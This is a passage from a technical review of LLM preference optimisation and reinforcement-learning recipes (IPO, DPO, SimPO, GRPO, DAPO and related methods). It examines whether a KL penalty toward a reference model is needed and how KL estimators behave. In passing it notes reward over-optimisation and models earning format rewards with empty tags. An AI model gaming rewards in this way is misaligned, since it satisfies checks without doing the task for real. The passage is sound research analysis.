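Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but $g$ is unknown. Azar and colleagues proved that a recorded preference can replace the difference in $g$. Let $I$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. For pairs drawn independently from $\mu$, the average of $(h - I/\tau)^2$ differs from the original loss only by a constant.

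Each recorded pair supplies two terms, one in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$. With the loser first, the target is 0, and swapping the responses only changes the sign of $h$. Averaging the two terms gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so IPO's loss is $(h - 1/(2\tau))^2$. This is smallest at $h = 1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$. If $h$ grows beyond that value, the loss rises and the gradient pushes the policy to reduce the gap.

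For two responses that appear equally often in the data, the best gap depends on how often people prefer the first:

| Preference for the first response | DPO's gap at β = 0.1 | IPO's gap at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

A gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the first response by about 148. If the reference model split its probability evenly between the two responses, IPO would give the first one 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 62% at $\tau = 1$. DPO would give it 100% at any β.

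Azar and colleagues tested this on three abstract responses with a fixed ranking, training for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO always ended up giving only the top response, however large the coefficient, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the coefficient was large. They didn't train a language model, and real DPO runs stop long before the gap is infinite. The gradient fades once $\beta h$ reaches about 5, which takes a gap of 50 at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.01. In a short run, a larger β therefore still limits the gap a good deal, though it doesn't set a fixed point where the gap stops growing.

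In the earlier pair of 100 and 60 tokens, the reference model's gap is −55 and the policy's is −47, so $h$ is 8. DPO and SimPO would both keep pushing the winner up relative to the loser, but IPO at $\tau = 0.1$ would push $h$ back down toward its target of 5.

### What IPO leaves free

IPO's loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss doesn't keep either probability near its value under the reference model. If both probabilities fall by a factor of a million, $h$ is unchanged.

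In an example from Azar and colleagues' appendix, the reference model gives three responses equal probability and the data compare only the first two. Suppose the first is always preferred and $\tau$ is 0.1. A policy with probabilities of 0.0148, 0.0001 and 0.985 then matches the ratio IPO requires almost perfectly, although it nearly always gives the response that nobody rated. The proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data cover every response the reference model could give. For a language model, the data cover almost none of them, so IPO restores the KL penalty's constraint on rated pairs, but the probabilities of other responses depend on the optimiser.

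Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target for the policy's gap is the reference model's gap plus $1/(2\tau)$. In the worked pair, that target is −55 + 5 = −50, so a policy that fits IPO perfectly still gives the loser a far higher total probability. This may be part of why IPO scored below DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparisons. The case for IPO depends on whether its coefficient controls distance from the reference model, which a chat benchmark doesn't measure.

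### Experiments that vary the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan isolated the reference model's effect by varying how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and recorded its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score and how often it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one on held-out pairs.

| β | AlpacaEval 2 | Winner more probable |
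|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% |

The best β was 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 used in earlier recipes, but at 0.005 the score was lower than at 0.1. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Both models did better with a weak penalty than with a strong one, but too weak a penalty hurt both.

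The last column also weakens the argument for SimPO's score. Meng and colleagues blamed DPO's weaker results on the mismatch between its reward and the policy's probabilities. Here, at β = 0.005, the policy ranked the pairs best but gave the worst answers of the trained models, so agreement between probabilities and preferences is evidently not enough to make a good model.

Liu, Liu and Cohan found that removing only the reference model from DPO didn't beat DPO at its best β. At that β, DPO also outperformed ORPO, which had been reported to do better than DPO. This doesn't overturn SimPO's result, because Meng and colleagues included β = 0.01 when they tuned DPO, and SimPO also uses length averaging. But it suggests that some methods without a reference model were reported to beat DPO because DPO's β was badly chosen. Liu, Liu and Cohan also found that using a stronger model as the reference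 helped only when it resembled the model being trained.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, argue for keeping the reference model only where it agrees with the human preference label. In their example, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the policy, with β = 1. The policy still favors the wrong response, but DPO's gradient is only 12% of its maximum because the policy has improved on the reference. Without the reference, it would be 73%. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference model's gap with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

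HyPO improved on DPO by a relative 41.2% on average across chat benchmarks with Mistral and Llama 3 models. Its adjustment affects many pairs: even when Yuan and colleagues used a SimPO-trained model as the reference, it gave the wrong response the higher summed log-probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback's pairs. Longer responses tend to have lower sums, so some of those pairs may be counted only because the winner is longer. Still, the most recent of these comparisons favours using the reference selectively over discarding it.

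### From fixed pairs to online training

All of these methods learn from a fixed dataset, so the policy never gets a score for a response it has just written. If a reward model would overrate a phrase that appears in none of the pairs, no update directly rewards that phrase. In online reinforcement learning, the policy may produce the phrase by chance, receive a high score and produce it more often in the next batch. SimPO's success with 500 updates on recorded responses is therefore weak evidence that the reference model is unnecessary over thousands of updates on responses the policy generates itself.

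SimPO and IPO provide no evidence about clipping, because they have no old policy and no probability ratio to clip. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of the data and the stabilising mechanism as separate choices, with clipping and the KL penalty as examples of stabilising mechanisms.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the transfer to online training directly. They derived SimPO from an optimisation problem that rewards entropy, then trained models on that problem online, using a learned reward model and replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus averaged over response length. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o-mini compare their summaries with human-written ones.

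| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷, better than before training |
| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In the stable run of the smallest model, an entropy coefficient of zero worked just as well, so the low learning rate was responsible for the stability. Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the directions in which the KL penalty and the entropy bonus push the policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and pulls it back. The entropy bonus rewards the policy more for text it considers unlikely, so it can reinforce the drift.

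They also narrowed the clipping range to as little as 10⁻⁴ on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the divergence between successive policies still grew and the model still over-optimised. This may be partly because clipping can't shrink the first update on a batch, however narrow the range. The experiments used one seed per setting and one summarisation task, and the odd result for the middle-sized model could be partly chance. They are also more a test of adding an entropy bonus than of simply removing the penalty.

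Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) later tested the plain case in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model online against a learned reward model, with and without the KL penalty. They also replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty on the ratio's distance from 1, which pulls the new policy back towards the old one. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

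| Step limit | KL penalty | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 6.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| Clipping | Yes | 21.8 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| Clipping | No | 22.1 | 8.2 | 44.1 |
| Quadratic penalty | Yes | 20.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |
| Quadratic penalty | No | 22.5 | 11.6 | 54.2 |

Dropping the KL penalty slightly improved both chat scores but lowered the IFEval score by between one and three points. Replacing clipping had a larger effect, recovering 8.6 points on IFEval with the KL penalty and 10.1 without it. At these default settings, the kind of step limit mattered more than the reference model, but of the four combinations, clipping without the KL penalty lost the most instruction-following ability.

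## Why did reasoning-model recipes drop the KL penalty, and do their experiments support it?

Developers of reasoning models gave four reasons for dropping the KL penalty: the model has to move far from its starting point, a rule-based reward doesn't mislead training the way a learned one can, the reference model takes up memory and computing time, and the penalty holds back learning. In most of their experiments, removing a weak penalty raised mathematics scores a little or made no difference, but two studies found that training deteriorated without one. The experiments are weaker evidence about clipping, because several of the best-known recipes use only one update per batch, in which case clipping has no effect.

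### Moving far from the starting model

Yu and colleagues explain in four sentences of *DAPO* (2025) why they dropped the KL penalty. They write that learning from human preferences aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it too far from the initial model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning, they argue, can diverge a great deal from its initial distribution, so "this restriction is not necessary".

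The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If a model has to move a long way to reason well, a penalty on distance hinders it, but the penalty's benefits might outweigh that harm. The amount of harm depends on β and on the length of the response, because the penalty adds up over tokens. Suppose the policy's next-token distribution has an average KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference model's.

| Response length | Total KL divergence | Charge at β = 0.04 | Charge at β = 0.001 |
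|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 4 | 0.1 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. When the KL coefficient β is 0.04, as in the original GRPO run, the KL penalty on a long response is four times that difference. When β is 0.001, the penalty is a tenth of the difference. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which at least halves both penalties relative to the reward, but the first is still 40 times the second. DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty is therefore convincing against a β of 0.04 but much weaker against 0.001, the value that most later comparisons use.

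Yu and colleagues also didn't test dropping the KL penalty separately. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and reported its AIME 2024 score as they added each change to the ones before it.

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
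| Weight every token equally | 42 |
| Replace problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The table has no separate row for removing the KL penalty. If the plain GRPO run included the penalty, a later run removed it along with some other change. If it didn't, none of the runs used the penalty. Either way, we can't attribute any of the 20 points to dropping it.

Later researchers nevertheless cite DAPO as evidence for dropping the KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) cites it for the claim that the penalty is unnecessary in long reasoning and can do harm. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, list it among works showing that a higher clipping limit and no penalty can improve performance. DAPO shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can reach 50 on AIME without a penalty, but not that the model would have done worse with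 one.

### Rewards computed by a rule

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, makes the argument that most directly addresses the penalty's original purpose. Developers train a learned reward model on responses from the reference model, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that kind of text. A rule that compares an answer with the known correct one scores it the same way regardless of which model wrote it, so the policy doesn't need to stay close to the reference model's responses.

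Liu, Chen and colleagues then set β to zero for the rest of their work. They did not compare this with training that kept the penalty. To support the idea that dropping it may improve scores, they cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open recipe with its own experiment on the question. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to training that also rewards short responses, since a program can measure length as easily as it can check an answer.

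The reasoning seems right for numerical answers, but only about one of the penalty's possible roles. When a rule checks the answer, the penalty is no longer needed to keep a learned reward trustworthy, but it may still help stabilise training or preserve abilities that the rule doesn't measure. Some rules are also easier to satisfy wrongly than a check on a final answer. For example, many recipes add a reward for following a format, which a model can sometimes earn with empty tags.

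### The cost of a reference model

Dropping the KL penalty removes the need for a reference model, which saves a useful but modest amount of memory and computation on a large cluster. The reference model is a frozen copy of the weights, and it requires an extra pass over every response. For a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, the copy takes 64 GB. Training the policy with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, before counting intermediate results, so the copy adds about an eighth to that. The extra pass takes roughly a third as much computation as the forward and backward passes of one update, and generating the responses usually takes longer than either the extra pass or the update.

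When a team has few GPUs, memory limits can be reason enough to drop the KL penalty. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on exam questions for PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company. They dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of their two H100 GPUs.

Their use of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weakens that reason. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which here made up 0.15% of all parameters. Switching those matrices off restores the starting model, so a LoRA run can compute the reference model's probabilities without a second copy, though it still needs the extra pass. The memory argument therefore applies mainly to full fine-tuning. Even there, it is a reason to accept some loss of quality if necessary, not evidence that dropping the penalty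 causes no loss.

### Experiments that favour removal

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training without a KL penalty to training with one in either the reward or the loss. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO and rewarded only correct answers. The run without a penalty had the highest average score on the mathematics sets MATH500 and AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its responses also grew longer. An earlier test on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues add that removing the penalty leaves fewer settings to tune.

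Hu and colleagues don't give a value for β, so the penalties may have been too strong. The experiment also can't show that clipping is enough on its own, because they made exactly one policy update on each batch of 8,192 responses and clipping therefore had no effect.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative comparison. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained the first stage with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.001 in the loss, then ran the second stage twice from the final checkpoint, once with the same penalty and once without it. Both runs made two updates per batch, so clipping could act in each. With the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model fell rapidly towards zero, and the AIME 2024 score improved little once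 the policy was close to the reference again. He, Liu and colleagues therefore set β to zero in every stage for the models they released.

The same β let the policy move away from the reference model in the first stage but pulled it back in the second, possibly because the training conditions changed between stages. He and colleagues usually limit responses to about 8,000 tokens in the first stage and 16,000 in the second. In one of their runs, around 40% of responses hit the first limit at the start, so the model gained much of its early reward by writing shorter responses. Doubling the limit reduces the benefit of short responses. At the start of each stage, they also discard any problem that the model solved every time in the previous one. Both changes reduce the reward for what the model has just learned, while the KL penalty for having learned it stays the same. If this explains the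 result, it is stronger evidence against keeping an old reference model when the task changes than against KL penalties in general.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. In their tests on mathematics problems, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO left average accuracy (pass@1) about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

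This result is hard to explain by saying that the penalty kept the policy too close to the base model. In the same paper, Yue and colleagues found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions at large k, so a policy that stayed closer to the base model should have had a higher pass@128. The penalty may have changed training in some other way, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance. The result is a reason to doubt that a small penalty protects variety, but it doesn't explain why removing the penalty helps.

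Comparisons from 2026 found smaller effects. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), which trains a model to choose among styles of reasoning, removing the penalty raised scores by an average of 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The experiments used AIME 2024 and 2025, which total 60 problems, so each gain amounts to little more than one problem. *iGRPO* (2026) tried penalties up to 0.001, found only marginal gains, and chose zero to make training simpler. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty did not noticeably change how often models succeeded at their training tasks.

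### Does the penalty hold back learning?

Papers on these recipes often attribute such gains to exploration. *Learning When to Think* trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. The starting model rarely answers at once or stops its reasoning early, and a penalty for diverging from that model would make these behaviors harder to learn.

This argument is right that the penalty discourages such a change, but a small penalty does so only weakly. If training raises the policy's chance of stopping early from 1% to 90% at one point in a response, the KL divergence there is about 3.8. The resulting penalty is 0.15 at β = 0.04 and 0.004 at β = 0.001. At the lower value, an accuracy gain of even one percentage point would outweigh it. The penalty becomes a serious obstacle when a change affects thousands of tokens, as in the earlier calculation for long responses.

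Chen and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty or clipping suppresses a model's rare successes, an effect that should be greatest on hard problems. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school competition mathematics and tracked the problems it initially solved less than 10% of the time. About 30% of these stayed below 10% after training, even though the model had sometimes been rewarded for solving them during training. Neither removing the penalty nor raising the upper clipping limit made any difference to these problems.

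Chen and colleagues also found that correct responses to the problems that stayed unsolved weren't less likely under the reference model than correct responses to the others, and that clipping affected all groups about equally. They attribute the failure to how the model represents the unsolved problems, with updates from the rest of the training data pushing the weights in directions that didn't help solve them. The penalty wasn't what kept the very small model used in the main tests from learning its hardest problems, but larger models could behave differently.

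### Experiments that favour a penalty

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for keeping a penalty. Its method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Archer applies wide clipping limits and no KL penalty to the top 20%, which include many of the words that set the direction of an argument. It applies narrower limits and a small penalty to the rest, which more often complete a fact or a word. Setting that penalty to zero therefore removes the KL term altogether.

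Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. It scored 16.7 before training and 26.0 after ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty. The clipping columns give ε.

| KL weight, low-entropy tokens | Clipping, low-entropy tokens | Clipping, high-entropy tokens | LiveCodeBench |
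|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 26.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 26.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 24.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 28.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 26.0 |

Without the penalty, entropy dropped quickly and the model began to repeat itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this a collapse, although the final score was still about 10 points higher than before training. Archer led GRPO by 3.4 points with the penalty and 0.6 without it, so most of its improvement over GRPO depended on the KL term. The benchmark has 279 problems, so the difference between Archer's scores with and without the penalty (29.4 and 26.6) is about eight problems. The best KL weight also lies in a narrow range, since 0.005 did no better than zero.

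The lower half of the table gives some evidence on whether clipping can replace the KL penalty. Tightening the clipping limits on low-entropy tokens slowed learning, much as a heavier penalty did, and loosening them led to faster repetition, much as a lighter penalty did. Clipping and the penalty therefore have partly similar effects on these tokens. But every clipping run kept the penalty weight at 0.001, so the experiments don't show whether tighter clipping can prevent the deterioration without the penalty.

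Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) saw a more complete failure in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They used GRPO and LoRA to train Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and video, to answer questions about the sizes and positions of objects in a room. Training easily collapsed with β at zero, and a β of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. As evidence, they show a curve of how often the model followed the required format, not benchmark scores for the two settings.

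A penalty that small should have almost no influence on the best policy. Even a token that the reference model gave a one-in-a-billion chance lowers the reward by only about 0.002 each time the policy writes it. The penalty may instead help after the model breaks. If every response to a question gets zero reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no gradient. The penalty then supplies the only gradient pushing the model back, and Adam would enlarge it. This is a guess, but it would explain why such a tiny penalty was enough. If it is right, the penalty helped here by letting the model recover from a bad state, which clipping can't do.

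Two other results can look like evidence for the penalty but concern different questions. In *Where to Look* (2026), models explore a scene to find a given viewpoint. GRPO lowered the score from 24.8 to 15.0 at β = 0.05 and to 9.4 at β = 0.01. The score fell further with the weaker penalty, but training hurt the model at both settings, so the fault was probably in the training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards when β was zero, although clipping was still in place. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from the old policy, because the models started from scratch and had no reference model. The collapse shows that clipping can be too weak even as a limit on each step, but it has no bearing on whether to penalize distance from a reference model.

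### What the comparisons share

Five comparisons isolate the penalty most directly.

| Comparison | Model | Penalty tested against none | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 7B base | In the reward and in the loss | Higher scores |
| He and colleagues | 7B distilled | 0.001, second stage only | Higher AIME score |
| Yue and colleagues | 7B | 0.001 | Same pass@1, higher pass@128 |
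| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 1.5B distilled | 0.001 and 0.005, low-entropy tokens only | Lower than 0.001, similar to 0.005 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, 2B or 7B | 0.0001 | Collapse |

The models in these comparisons all have 7 billion parameters or fewer. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero include 32-billion-parameter models trained without a penalty, but neither reports a matching run with one. Four of the comparisons use mathematics, code or science questions. None of the comparisons that state their β values includes more than two positive ones, and the Archer results suggest that a fivefold change in β can eliminate the penalty's benefit.

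One proposed explanation for the disagreement is the starting model. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeat a suggestion from ProRL, a recipe that keeps the penalty, that removing it suits base models but not models that have already had extensive supervised fine-tuning. Not all the evidence fits this explanation, because He and colleagues started from a distilled model and got better results without the penalty, as did *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* with a 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

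A difference in the other restraints fits these results better. He and colleagues used an entropy bonus in both of their runs that switched on whenever the policy's entropy fell below a target of 0.2. The unpenalised Archer run had no such bonus, and falling entropy was the first sign of trouble. Both experiments used models from the same family and a β of 0.001. The entropy bonus plausibly played the same role in He and colleagues' runs as the KL penalty did in the Archer experiment, although nobody has tested the two with everything else equal.

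The comparisons also use narrow measures, mostly task scores, response length or entropy. Liu, Wang and colleagues tracked repetition, and Yue and colleagues measured pass@k. Hu and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 83.3 before training, but they had no penalised version to compare it with. If the penalty preserves abilities outside mathematics and code, these experiments would mostly not detect it.

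### What restrains the models instead

Omitting the penalty was still common in 2026, although DeepSeek has kept a KL term in its recipes. The reasons for omitting it had changed little. *Learning When to Think* cites exploration, *iGRPO* cites simplicity, and Rastogi and colleagues cite memory use. But recipes without a KL penalty differ a great deal in what else constrains the policy.

| System | Policy updates per batch | Other restraints |
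|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 16 | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.28 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1 | None from clipping or an entropy bonus |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 2 | Clipping and an entropy bonus |
| Skywork-OR1-7B and 32B | 1 | An entropy bonus |

Of these, only DAPO lists clipping as its sole restraint, while Skywork-OR1-Math-7B combines clipping with an entropy bonus. The code for Open-Reasoner-Zero and the other two Skywork models also contains the clipped objective, but the clipping never changes a gradient in those models.

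He and colleagues deliberately used one update per batch. They trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model with one, two and four updates per batch, without a KL penalty. With two or four updates, clipping could take effect, but entropy fell to very small values within a few steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update, scores rose more slowly but ended higher. The single-update run lasted 2,700 steps without an entropy bonus and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024.

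That run had neither a KL penalty nor effective clipping, and it used 1,024 responses per batch, the same number as the one-update Countdown runs that collapsed within 800 steps. So training without either restraint isn't always unstable. The experiments differ in model, task and how they average the loss over tokens, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. In practice, fresh data can matter more to stability than clipping does.

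Rastogi and colleagues trained Aryabhata 2 for about 6,000 steps without a reference model, but other parts of their recipe still restrained how the model changed. They used a clipped objective with a raised upper limit, and LoRA confined the changes to a small set of added weights. When the reward stopped improving, they also merged several earlier checkpoints into a weighted average to reduce instability. Averaging moves the weights back towards earlier versions of the model, which has part of the effect of a penalty towards a recent reference model.

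## Does the verdict change if the KL term is estimated correctly or its reference is updated?

The verdict partly changes. Most of the experiments that favoured dropping the KL penalty used GRPO's version of it with a fixed reference model. The gradient of that version isn't the gradient of the KL divergence it estimates. Training with a corrected penalty beat training without one in some later experiments but not in others. Updating the reference removes an obstacle to long runs, but the penalty then no longer limits how far the model moves in total.

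### Three estimates of one divergence

The KL divergence at one position in a response is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Most training code avoids that sum by estimating the divergence from the single token that the policy sampled. If $w$ is the reference model's probability of that token divided by the policy's, the three common estimates are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

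The older form of the penalty, inside the reward, estimates the KL divergence with $k_1$, and GRPO uses $k_3$. In the earlier example, the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the policy gives them 0.5 each, so the true divergence is 1.61.

| Sampled token | $w$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common under the reference | 1.98 | −0.68 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
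| Rare under the reference | 0.02 | 3.91 | 7.65 | 2.93 |
| Average | | 1.61 | 3.94 | 1.61 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased, meaning they equal the true value on average, while $k_2$ is biased. In this example $k_3$ also varies less from token to token than $k_1$, so it is a good measure of how far a policy has moved.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training uses the penalty's gradient, which can be biased even when the estimate of the penalty's value is unbiased. When the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula for each sampled token and treats the batch as fixed. But changing the policy also changes how often each token appears, and the computed gradient omits this effect.

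In the example, raising the rare token's logit slightly increases the true divergence at a rate of 1.15. These are the average rates that training would use instead:

| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 1.15 |
| $k_2$ | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| $k_3$ | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the effects of the two tokens cancel, so the penalty adds noise but no pull towards the reference model. With $k_3$ in the loss, the rate of 0.49 is exactly the rate for the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained. GRPO therefore reports $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ but reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the right rate, because the optimiser then makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, as it does with any tokens that lower the reward.

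With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has let one of them fall to 0.01. $k_3$ is about 45 for that token and 0.19 for the other. The policy then gets a large penalty whenever it produces the token it should produce more often, so training makes that token even rarer.

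Summing the KL term over the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors at any single position, because the policy's probabilities would then appear in the formula itself. Hongyu Zang argued in a post on GRPO that moving the penalty from the reward to the loss requires this full sum, especially when the samples come from an older policy.

### Testing the estimators in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much these errors matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with fresh samples for every update and β from 0.05 to 1.

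| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Stable, with the highest scores | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

For Qwen at β = 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward scored a relative 6.2% higher than using $k_3$ in the loss on two mathematics tests, and 19.1% higher on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. The correction helped both models, but only Qwen gained more on science than on mathematics, the training subject. Shah and colleagues found that neither the models' entropy nor their divergence from the reference explained the gap in scores.

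These results are better evidence about how to apply a penalty than about whether to have one. In both stable configurations, scores fell as β rose, and the smallest β tested was 50 times the 0.001 that many reasoning recipes use. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did better than the runs with β at 0.1.

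The penalty was more useful when samples were stale. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown while generating samples in parallel, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. With β = 0.005, either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on mathematics. The Countdown runs used Dr. GRPO, whose standard objective includes clipping, so clipping alone was apparently not enough to keep them stable. However, the penalty may have been compensating for numerical differences between the sampling and training software, since Shen and colleagues trained without clipping on much older samples once they had removed those differences.

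### The missing weight on old samples

GRPO's penalty is also wrong whenever a batch is used for more than one update. Suppose the old policy gave the rare token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.25. The rare token still makes up half the batch, so the plain average of $k_3$ is 1.15, almost twice the true divergence of 0.60. Multiplying each token's estimate by its current probability divided by its old one (0.5 for the rare token and 1.5 for the common one) corrects the average to 0.60.

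GRPO applies this ratio to the advantage but not to the penalty, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. DeepSeek's developers adopted the correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where the penalty on each token is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,\big(w - \log w - 1\big)$$

Multiplying by the ratio also corrects the gradient at each position. The weight on the token's log-probability becomes $-\log w$ times the ratio, instead of the $1 - w$ that plain $k_3$ gives. The correction matters even with one update per batch, because the ratio then equals 1 but still has a gradient. For the token whose probability had fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, $w$ is 50, so plain $k_3$ pushes the probability up with a weight of 49 and the corrected version with a weight of 3.9. DeepSeek's developers blame the large,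 unbounded weights of plain $k_3$ for noisy updates that degrade the model's text and destabilise training. The formula makes this plausible, but they don't report a run that isolates the correction.

Zhang and colleagues built the correct weights into a family of methods called RPG (regularised policy gradient) and trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 400 steps. The four versions' best scores ranged from 52.6% to 61.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.4% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. On AIME 2025 they ranged from 48.7% to 52.1%, compared with 47.4% for DAPO. These results support a well-built limit on how far the policy moves from its recent state, rather than a penalty towards the starting model, because RPG also changes how clipping works and its penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the policy that is replaced periodically.

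RPG weakens the argument that dropping the penalty saves memory. Its reference is the policy that generated the samples, so the training code can store that policy's probabilities instead of keeping a second model on the GPUs.

### Charging a token for what follows it

Even with the right weight, a KL term in the loss penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model. But an early token can commit the response to an unusual method for the next thousand tokens. The exact solution assumes a penalty on the divergence of the whole response, which would penalize that early token for all the later departures as well.

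Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, add this missing part. Their method, FRPO, calculates GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response:

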